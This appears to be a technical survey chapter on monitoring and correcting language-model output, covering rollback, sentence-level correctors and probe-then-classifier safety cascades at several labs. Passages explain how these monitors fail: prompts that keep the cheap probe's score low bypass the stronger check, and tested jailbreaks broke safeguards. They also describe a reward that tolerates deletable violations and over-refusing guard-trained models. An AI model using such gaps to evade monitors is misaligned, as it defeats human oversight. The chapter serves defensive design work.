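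*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) compares two frequencies of feedback from a checker that accepts only valid proofs. ProofCoder is an AI agent that writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq as a series of commands called tactics, such as splitting a claim into cases. In one version, the agent submits one tactic at a time and sees what remains to be proved after each. In the other, it submits a whole proof, or the rest of a partial one, and gets feedback on the whole submission. Both versions can also inspect the proof at any intermediate point.

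The tests used 280 statements about C programs, including 80 about code from the Linux kernel. Each pair of figures gives the tactic version first and the whole-proof version second:

| Statements | Model | Proved | Average cost | Requests to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from a verification contest | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 111 / 113 | $0.52 / $0.35 | 521 / 567 |
| 200 from a verification contest | GPT-6 Sol | 119 / 120 | $0.090 / $0.084 | 6 / 206 |
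| 80 from Linux | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 / 31 | $1.18 / $0.97 | 107 / 203 |
| 80 from Linux | GPT-6 Sol | 46 / 48 | $0.29 / $0.18 | 14 / 98 |

Neither the whole-proof version nor the tactic version consistently proved more statements, so letting a capable agent decide when to check its progress seems to work about as well as giving it feedback after every tactic. The whole-proof version made far more requests to inspect intermediate points in three of the four settings, because it didn't receive that information automatically. With GPT-6 Sol on the contest statements, it made 34 times as many requests, but still only about one per statement. The tactic version got a report after every tactic, and its proofs averaged about 11 tactics. The whole-proof version therefore received less feedback in total, and it was cheaper in every setting.

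Keeping the valid part of a failed proof also helped the agent. When Afonso and colleagues made the whole-proof version start again after every failure, the number of contest statements it proved with GPT-6 Sol fell from 120 to 81.

A sound checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it is useful. In one example, an older proof-writing agent found the right way to split a claim into two cases, then spent the rest of its budget on rewrites that led away from the fact it needed. The developer still has to choose how often to check, but a bad choice only wastes computation or leaves the problem unsolved.

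The guarantee also covers only the statement the checker receives. Afonso and colleagues prevented the agent from changing the statement or using commands that leave gaps in a proof. Ordinary software tests give a weaker guarantee, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

If a reliable check is slow or expensive, a developer can use a quicker or less expensive score to decide which candidates to check first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies this approach for finished answers. Its method gradually enlarges the pool of candidates and sends only the top-ranked ones to the verifier. A scoring mistake then delays a right answer but doesn't let a wrong one through. The method's guarantee assumes that candidates with higher scores are more likely to pass, which a developer can test on a small sample before relying on the ranking.

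## Correcting a sentence, rolling back or rewriting the answer

Unlike a search, which can drop a bad candidate and continue with another, a corrector usually has only one text and must decide how much of it to replace. It can replace the latest sentence, roll back by deleting recent text and letting the model continue from an earlier point, or rewrite the finished answer. Small repairs are quicker, but they fail when the cause of the fault lies outside the replaced text.

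### What redrawing costs

Suppose a model writes responses of 25 sentences with 20 tokens each, and each sentence has an independent 4% chance of being faulty. A perfect overseer rejects every fault, and the model redraws until no faults remain. Only 36% of complete responses ($0.96^{25}$) are clean, so the average number of tokens written is

$$\frac{500}{0.96^{25}} \approx 1{,}390 \ \text{(whole responses)} \qquad \frac{500}{0.96} \approx 521 \ \text{(single sentences)}$$

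There are also designs in between, and the differences grow quickly with length:

| What the system deletes after a fault | Tokens written, 25 sentences | Tokens written, 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The whole response, once finished | 1,390 | 119,000 |
| Everything so far, as soon as the fault appears | 887 | 29,100 |
| The faulty sentence and the one before it | 543 | 2,170 |
| The faulty sentence | 521 | 2,080 |

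When faults are rare, it hardly matters whether the overseer redraws whole responses or single sentences. At a fault rate of 0.4%, a 25-sentence response takes 553 tokens with whole-response redraws and 502 with sentence redraws. False alarms add many more tokens to whole-response redraws. At a higher fault rate, if the overseer wrongly rejects 1% of good sentences, the total rises from 1,390 to about 1,780 tokens for whole-response redraws, but only from 521 to 526 for sentence redraws.

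All of these figures are based on the assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but rollback experiments suggest that this is often far from true.

### Rewriting the finished answer

Early learned correctors revised complete outputs. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2023) paired a generator with a separate corrector that revises the draft and can then revise the result again. The corrector improved results on writing programs to solve mathematics problems, including required words in a text and avoiding toxic text, even when it was much smaller than the generator.

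*Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* trains a corrector without needing human-written corrections. The system samples many drafts and revisions, scores them, and pairs each output with a better one. It favours pairs of similar texts, so the corrector learns to improve a draft without changing more than necessary.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chatbots in *Aligner*. Their corrector, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, reads the question and the complete answer, then writes a new answer. They first trained it to copy answers unchanged, because a corrector that can't copy will damage good text. They then trained it on answers that GPT-4, Llama 2 70B or human annotators had revised. One trained Aligner works with many models, including those available only over the internet, because it needs only their finished answers.

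The method was tested on 11 models. The abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but that figure matches the average for two tests on empathetic dialogue and dialogue summaries. On two sets of ordinary and harmful questions, the average gain was 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. On one of those sets, however, Llama 2 70B's helpfulness fell by 6.6%.

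A corrector that sees the finished answer can, in principle, fix a bad plan or add a missing warning. But the user has to wait for the whole draft before the corrector starts writing.

### Replacing each sentence

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. After the main model generates a sentence, a small corrector takes the question, the corrected answer so far and the new sentence, then copies the sentence or rewrites it. The main model generates the next sentence from the corrected version, and the cycle repeats. An early correction can therefore influence everything that follows, but the main model has to continue from text it didn't write.

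With a 2-billion-parameter corrector on Llama 2 70B, the published abstract by Lou and colleagues gives improvements of 76.1% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These percentages don't mean that the answers were 76% more helpful. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score is the number of wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons:

$$\omega = \frac{N_{\text{win}} - N_{\text{loss}}}{N_{\text{win}} + N_{\text{loss}} + N_{\text{tie}}} \times 100\%$$

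A score of +76.1% could mean winning 80% of the comparisons, losing 3.9% and tying 16.1%. Without ties, a score of +36.0% means winning 68% and losing 32%.

The two headline scores also come from different settings. They depend on the number of rounds, where one round is a cycle of writing and correcting:

| Corrector | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Stream Aligner, 1 round | +63.2% | −29.2% |
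| 3 rounds | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 rounds | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 7 rounds | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 rounds | +9.9% | +22.2% |
| Aligner | +21.3% | +7.2% |

No single setting achieves both headline gains. An earlier version of the abstract reported both figures from round 7, which is fairer. Harmlessness was below zero in 6 of the 11 settings, and it dropped by 33 points between the third and fourth rounds. Lou and colleagues attribute such swings to unstable evaluation, so picking the best round after the fact probably exaggerates the benefit.

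The comparison with Aligner has another problem. The scores in the last row are identical to those Ji and colleagues published for the same model on HarmfulQA, but Lou and colleagues say they drew their test questions from other collections. If they reused the older scores, the two correctors were tested on different questions, so the table can't show which is better.

The mathematics experiment is stronger evidence because it includes a rerun of Aligner with the same main model, Llama 3 70B. A 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner improved accuracy about as much as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. This makes sense if a whole-answer corrector has to solve much of the problem itself, while a sentence corrector only has to fix one step before the larger model continues. The gains were small, though. An 8-billion-parameter Stream Aligner added 3.5 percentage points, and a 70-billion-parameter one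 added 3.6 after 15 rounds.

The difference in delay is clearer. Aligner took 10 times as long as Stream Aligner to deliver its first token, because it had to wait for the complete draft. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the small corrector writing more of the text.

### Rolling back and trying again

Instead of having another model rewrite a sentence, an operator can delete it and have the original model try again. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, built such a system for harmful text:

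1. The service hides the newest 40 tokens from the user in a buffer.
2. After every 20 tokens, a guard reads the request and the whole response so far.
3. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the buffer and restores the model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier.
4. The model refills the buffer, usually with some extra guidance. The guard checks again, up to a set number of attempts.

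In one form of guidance, the model criticises its own deleted text, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the buffer and becomes part of the answer, so the user may see the response change direction partway through.

On BeaverTails, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to five attempts, the guidance made most of the difference:

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality score | Average wait, tokens |
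|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28% | – | – |
| Rollback, then an ordinary redraw | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Rollback, then the opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54 |
| Rollback, then full self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

The second row shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. If each redraw had succeeded half the time, five attempts would have cut the harmful rate to about 0.4%. It fell only to 10.06%, which is consistent with about 1 redraw in 25 succeeding. At that rate, repairing one 20-token sentence takes 500 tokens on average, as many as rewriting the whole 25-sentence response. The guard may have missed some of the remaining harmful responses, so the true success rate could be higher, but plain redrawing isn't enough when the request makes harmful output likely.

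Rollback also limits the side effects of strong guidance. Hu and colleagues tried contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that an uncensored version of the model favours. Using it at full strength on every token cut harmful responses to 6.55% but reduced the quality score to almost zero. Using it only after a rollback cut harmful responses to 4.57% and kept the quality score at 49.6.

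The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of CARE with its token-level guard, a 40-token buffer and five retries on the Qwen3-4B model. The safety rate is the percentage of responses that a much larger Qwen model judged safe. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same report, which trained the model itself with rewards for safe, helpful answers:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safety rate | Average wait, tokens | Safety rate with reasoning | Average wait with reasoning, tokens |
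|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | – | 43.8% | – |
| With CARE | 85.7% | 70.1 | 72.0% | 101.0 |
| Trained for safety | 86.5% | – | 83.4% | – |

CARE's definition of the wait includes the 40 tokens needed to fill the buffer before the user sees anything. The rollbacks themselves therefore added only about 30 tokens per response, or 61 with reasoning. At 80 tokens per second, the total waits are about 0.9 and 1.3 seconds.

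A model can easily reach a high safety rate by refusing everything. In the same report, a model trained only to satisfy the guard reached 99.7% and refused over 95% of the time. The CARE results include no refusal rate, but quality scores rose from 50.0 to 66.4 without reasoning and from 58.1 to 67.8 with it. That makes blanket refusal less likely, though there could still be many unnecessary refusals. An operator who can train the model seems to get at least as much safety without the wait, but CARE has the advantage of working without retraining.

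### Models that delete their own text

A model can also learn to decide for itself when to roll back. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models that have started an unsafe answer to write a special reset marker and then begin again. The service discards everything before the marker.

After being shown examples of resets, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to safety prompts. Preference training, which rewarded resets that led from unsafe to safe text, raised this to 49.9%. The model then gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

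The models reset half the time to prevent a few percent of unsafe responses, so they discard a lot of harmless text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms. On safety prompts, users waited an extra second for the first useful token, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset marker slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

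Restarting is wasteful when the fault comes late. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, give the example of pages of correct code that contain one offensive comment. They trained models to name the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. For the first stage of training, they planted harmful passages in good answers, so they knew exactly what to delete and how the answer should continue. In the second stage, a critic judged the model's own attempts:

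| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in the answer | −1 |

The first two rows have the same reward, so the reward does little to discourage a violation that the model can reliably delete. If 90% of its corrections succeed, writing a violation and then trying to delete it earns 0.88 on average. A streaming service could therefore expose users to more harm than the reward reflects. To prevent this, the service has to hold back at least as much text as the model might delete. With a 40-token buffer, a command to delete 60 tokens arrives after the user has received the first 20.

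On a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against the original model and 1% against the trained one. The trained model's rate rose to 18% when Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion command everywhere, and to 7% when they blocked it only in the middle of the answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from deletion, and much of that from deletion outside the middle. The trained model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about half a point of the original's.

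Both methods hide the deleted text from the user but keep it in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe attempt can help the model write a safer one. That may be right for a refusal, but errors left in the context can also cause more errors, as in the experiments on self-conditioning. CARE avoids the problem by restoring the model's earlier state, although its self-criticism prompt puts the deleted text back in the context.

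### What a local repair leaves behind

Suppose a user asks for a diet and the model begins, "Here is a five-day plan to lose ten kilos." For day 2, it recommends eating nothing, and the overseer deletes that sentence. The goal in the opening is still to lose ten kilos in five days, so any replacement that fits the plan is likely to be dangerous too.

CARE's results show the same pattern. With a 20-token buffer, allowing more attempts cut the share of harmful responses to about 4.5%, where it levelled off. With a single attempt, lengthening the buffer to as much as 60 tokens cut it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. A longer buffer lets the system delete more of the text that led to the violation. Quality fell gradually with both more attempts and longer buffers. In another test, the system used strong contrastive decoding for the rest of the answer after the first rollback.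 This produced fewer harmful responses than correcting only the flagged buffers (3.54% against 4.57%), but also lower quality.

Text written after the fault may depend on it. In the coat example, changing "78" to "68" in line 2 fully repairs the answer only if line 3 hasn't been written yet. If an overseer discovers at the end of a 25-sentence answer that sentence 5 is wrong, replacing that sentence takes 20 tokens but may leave contradictions. Rolling back to sentence 5 means rewriting 21 sentences, or 420 tokens. Most of the saving from local repair therefore depends on finding the fault quickly.

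Repeated editing can also make an answer drift from what the user needed. Stream Aligner's helpfulness score fell from 76.1% after three rounds to 9.9% after ten, which Lou and colleagues attribute to excessively long answers. Each edit can also introduce a new mistake. If every sentence in a 25-sentence answer starts out good, a corrector that damages 1% of the sentences it handles will still damage at least one sentence in 22% of such answers. Accepting or rejecting sentences one at a time also distorts which answers survive, as the lake example showed.

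### Finding the place to repair

Rolling back an answer requires choosing where to restart. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best model they tried, found the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases.

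They then gave PaLM 2 the true location. The model kept the steps before the mistake, redrew the faulty step and continued to a new answer. The first redraw often repeated the old step word for word, so they allowed up to eight attempts to get a different one. For comparison, they also ran the procedure from random locations:

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
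|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location fixed roughly twice as many answers on most puzzles, and more than three times as many for brackets, but over half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. The procedure also changed some answers from right to wrong when they had been right despite a faulty step. If it fixes and breaks answers at the rates seen for shuffled objects, it improves overall accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues estimate that a detector has to find the right location 60% to 70% of the time for the repairs to be worthwhile.

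Models newer than PaLM 2 still have difficulty locating the first mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find it in a student's solution even when given a reference solution, although a corrected version of the student's own work helped. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models that monitored reasoning identified the exact first wrong step in 26% of faulty solutions. Giving them the answer raised this to 38% and cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38% to 17%, but the share in which they flagged a step after the first mistake rose from 21% to 35%.

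A rollback can fail if the flag comes after the original mistake, because the mistake stays in the text that the model continues from. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that corrections are more likely to succeed when the model regenerates from an error-free beginning. Smaller models more often missed the first error and so kept it. The paper's reference error locations came from a consensus of language-model judges, which could all make the same mistakes.

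Describing a mistake to a model may help more than showing where it is. *MMErroR* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 200 examples with faulty reasoning. Showing a model the faulty reasoning barely improved its answers, and marking the wrong step improved them modestly. Naming the type of error helped most, especially for the strongest models. CARE's results are consistent with this, since self-criticism worked much better than an ordinary redraw from the same position.

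A designer can allow for slightly late flags by deleting more text than the overseer points to. In the 25-sentence example, deleting one extra sentence at every rollback raises the total only from 521 to 543 tokens and removes the original mistake whenever the flag is one sentence late.

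## Combining several units in one system

A service can combine units by scoring every token with a check that needs almost no compute, then using those scores to decide which exchanges a stronger overseer should read in full. This arrangement is called a cascade.

### From a token score to the whole exchange

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works like this:

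1. While the model writes, a probe scores each token from the model's activations, and a running average smooths the scores.
2. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judges the response together with the prompt.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is a weighted average of the two logits:

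$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier's is −3 (5%). The combined logit is −0.25, or a 44% chance of harm. With a cutoff at 50%, the response continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, a probe paired with a classifier did better than two paired classifiers. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks used for testing, which inflates the results, but equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and classifier.

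In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

The probe's threshold can therefore be low, and it must be low because exchanges the probe doesn't escalate never reach the classifier. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the final decision stops 98% of those, the system stops about 93% of all harmful exchanges.

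### Where the savings come from

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the computation each one adds expressed as a percentage of what the oldest one added:

| System | Relative overhead | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
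| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the production system adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. An overhead of 3.5 doesn't mean 3.5% of the computation used to run Claude.

In the third system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and read everything, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two classifiers and $f$ is the share escalated, the average cost per exchange, in units of the larger classifier's cost, is

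$$C = c_1 + f c_2 = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433$$

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that (0.333). A first check with no overhead would save the full 77%, while halving the escalation rate would save only 12%.

A probe takes an estimated 377,000 or so operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so using a probe brings $c_1$ close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, $C$ then falls from 0.433 to 0.055, a factor of 7.9. The reported overheads, 27.8 and 3.5, differ by the same factor. The escalation rate now determines almost all of $C$, so doubling the rate roughly doubles $C$.

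The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated larger classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 2.3, so either the published figures are heavily rounded or the formula leaves out some computation.

The production system would refuse 500 requests per million, more than the two-classifier cascade's 360, though the researchers measured these rates at different times. Its lead in robustness is uncertain and much less well established than its savings. Paid attackers found one high-risk failure in 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-classifier cascade. If both systems were equally easy to break, 198,000 queries would produce one failure or none almost half the time.

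### Cheap monitors and what gets past them

The idea of using a probe this way comes partly from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They compared separate classifiers with methods that reuse the guarded model's own computation to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Retraining only the model's final layer worked slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25% to the model's computation. The best probes performed at a level between classifiers that added 2% and 9%.

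The study also compared probes that were trained the same way but pooled their token scores differently. The probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, while the one that used the peak of a short running average did far better. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has 10 consecutive dangerous tokens that each score 0.9, and the rest score 0.05. The overall average is 0.06, barely above the score of the other tokens, but the running average peaks at 0.9.

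As the first check in a cascade, the probe and the retrained layer each cut the computation needed for checking more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy. The true computation figures couldn't be published, so these results rest on the assumption that the probe takes 0.1% of the guarded model's computation and the retrained layer 4.25%. If the second check takes as much computation as the guarded model, a tenfold reduction requires sending it fewer than 9.9% of harmless prompts with the probe, or 5.75% with the retrained layer.

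These tests used attacks aimed at other classifiers. An attacker who knows about the cascade has an easier target, because a prompt that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the stronger classifier.

### Tiered systems at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A request passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if it is above the upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role, handling about 8% of requests, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. One setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

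The upper threshold avoids some calls to the language model, but it leaves the probe's most confident false alarms unreviewed. Anthropic's design escalates those cases too. Kramár and colleagues limit the problem by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the thresholds. Their study covers only prompts, so it can't show how well the cascade would stop a response midway.

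OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that can stop a response midway. Classifiers monitor the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models in sensitive domains. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the response or let it resume. Most users never wait, because the service pauses only suspicious responses.

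A second cascade covers all conversations. A fast classifier first decides only whether the topic is restricted, such as biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a language model trained to apply a written safety policy decides whether to block the response. A topic filter is simple to build, but it will escalate much of what a microbiology student writes, harmless or not. These reviews can use a lot of computation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some launches.

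The system card reports how many high-risk cases the second cascade caught in deliberately difficult tests:

| Domain | Checking prompts | Checking responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it. Together, the two checks catch 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, less than one percentage point more than the response check alone. They would catch 95% if they missed cases independently. Adding a second unit helps little when both checks miss the same cases.

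In every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found cybersecurity jailbreaks that broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards across many requests, often within hours. Its testers had far more inside information than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks and later used the same safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

A service can also change the unit for particular users and stream normally to everyone else. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a stream until additional checks pass, and show no text if they fail. OpenAI describes this delay as an initial, lower-consequence measure against a user who may be misusing the model.

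### Six questions, in order

A designer can narrow the choice by asking about the task first and the available tools afterwards:

1. How much text does it take to recognise the fault? Collect real examples and mark the earliest prefix from which a careful reader can tell. Any check before that point is a forecast.
2. Can anyone undo the exposure? If reading the text does the damage, the service has to hold it until a check passes. If a later correction is good enough, the service can show the text first. If nobody uses the text before it is finished, one check at the end is enough.
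3. How long will users wait? At 80 tokens per second, a half-second limit and a 36-millisecond check leave room for a buffer of 37 tokens. If the fault takes 200 tokens to recognise, that buffer can't contain it. The designer then has to hold suspicious responses for longer or accept some exposure.
4. Which labels are available? One label per exchange can train a probe. A chunk guard also needs labelled partial responses, and a process reward model needs step labels. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat its reasoning model. With few labels, a prompted judge is the realistic option, either at the end or behind a faster filter.
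5. How good is the overseer on unfinished text? Test it on prefixes cut where it would run in service. If it flags too many harmless ones, it can escalate instead of blocking, or run later.
6. How many false alarms per response are acceptable? Set each candidate's threshold to the same budget for the whole response, then compare how many faults each one catches and how early. In a cascade, the budget applies to the final decision. If 5% of harmless responses escalate and the final check wrongly blocks 1% of those, 0.05% of harmless responses are lost.

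The first three answers can rule out a unit however good the classifier is.

### Three applications

The answers below are plausible assumptions for three services, and a real operator would replace them with measurements.

| | Public chat service | Mathematics solver | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text needed | a sentence to a whole conversation | a step and its premises | a name, a claim or the whole draft |
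| Exposure | permanent | none until the solver answers | reversible until the person uses the draft |
| Acceptable delay | under a second | minutes | a few seconds after the draft is done |
| Labels | one per exchange | final answers, few step labels | sentences that people corrected |
| Overseer | weak probe, strong exchange classifier | best on finished solutions | better at added errors than omissions |
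| False alarm budget | 1 in 2,000 responses | a few discarded right answers | one wrong highlight in ten drafts |
| Choice | every token, then the exchange | whole solution | whole draft, with sentences highlighted |

For the chat service, a probe scores every token, and the stream pauses when the probe escalates an exchange to a second check. If that check takes 300 milliseconds and 5.5% of responses escalate once, the average added wait is about 17 milliseconds per response. The pause can't recall text sent before the probe reacted, so the service should also keep a small buffer, especially if it smooths the scores. An operator without access to the model's activations can use a chunk guard as the first check, though this takes more compute. Both designs need a separate check on the finished answer to catch a missing medical warning.

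The mathematics solver can write many solutions before anyone reads one. Suppose it writes 64, and a strong verifier uses 20 times as much compute per solution as a small outcome reward model. If the strong verifier uses one unit of compute per solution, checking all 64 takes 64 units. Ranking them with the small model and verifying only the top eight takes 11.2 units, or 82% less. The developer should check on problems with known answers how often the top eight include a right answer. If students will read the working, or the task is a proof, the solver also needs a check on each step.

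The person using the drafting tool can ignore a bad flag, so the tool can highlight doubtful sentences instead of blocking them. But people will stop looking at the highlights if there are too many. Suppose a draft has 25 sentences, one draft in ten contains a fault, and the overseer catches 80% of faults. If it wrongly flags 4% of good sentences, each draft gets about one false highlight, and only 7% of highlights mark real faults. If it wrongly flags 0.4% and still catches 80% of faults, that share rises to 44%. To catch omissions, the tool also needs the fact-by-fact check that Fox and colleagues used on medical notes.

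Human review only protects against errors in output that someone reads before it takes effect. If a drafting tool can also send email, it needs a check before sending. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an AI agent's task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before the agent continues. If the task is running through the developer interface, it stops.

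### Signs that the unit is wrong

Some patterns in an overseer's errors point to a badly chosen unit, but a weak classifier can produce many of the same patterns. Each one therefore needs a test:

| Sign | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms cluster on harmless openings | labels for whole exchanges applied to every token | sample continuations from the flagged openings and count how many turn harmful |
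| Faults come to light only at the final check | checks too sparse, or a fault that needs the whole text | give a strong judge successive prefixes and find where it first recognises the fault |
| False alarms rise with length | too many chances for a brief spike | compare harmless responses in several length bands |
| Misses rise with length | averaging over too much text | put the same fault in short and long texts |
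| Verdicts change when chunk boundaries move | faults split between checks | shift every boundary by half a chunk and count the changes |
| Every part passes but the whole is harmful | too little context | run the same classifier with and without the rest of the exchange |
| Repairs bring the same fault back | a cause outside the replaced text | roll back further and compare success rates |

To test alarms raised on the opening of a response, the designer has to generate continuations with the deployed model. The alarms are useful forecasts if most of these continuations turn harmful. If most stay harmless, the designer should change the labels or the training loss, or start checking later.

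If the guard detects faults only at the end of a response, running the strong judge on partial responses can show why. If the judge detects the faults a third of the way through, the guard is running too rarely or is too weak on partial responses. If the judge can't detect them before the last sentence either, more frequent checks won't help, and the service has to hold the response until the full text has been checked.

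The two length tests can point in opposite directions, as results from Kramár and colleagues show. They trained these three probes only on short prompts, then also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| How the probe pools token scores | Attacks missed, short / long | Ordinary prompts flagged, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 10.0% / 87.9% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
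| Highest token scores | 8.4% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 1.2% |

The probes miss attacks at similar rates on short prompts. On long prompts, averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the attack's signal, while using the highest token scores flags nearly half of ordinary prompts. A ten-token window largely avoids both problems, but tests on short prompts alone would have given a designer little reason to prefer it.

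A cascade's records don't show what the first check missed, so it also needs a test for misses. The operator can run known attacks through the probe alone and count how many it fails to escalate, and can also send a random sample of unescalated exchanges to the classifier. If 5.5% of traffic is escalated, auditing 0.5% of the rest adds about 9% to the classifier's work. Known attacks give a more precise miss rate because serious misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, but the random sample may turn up a kind of misuse missing from the attack collection.
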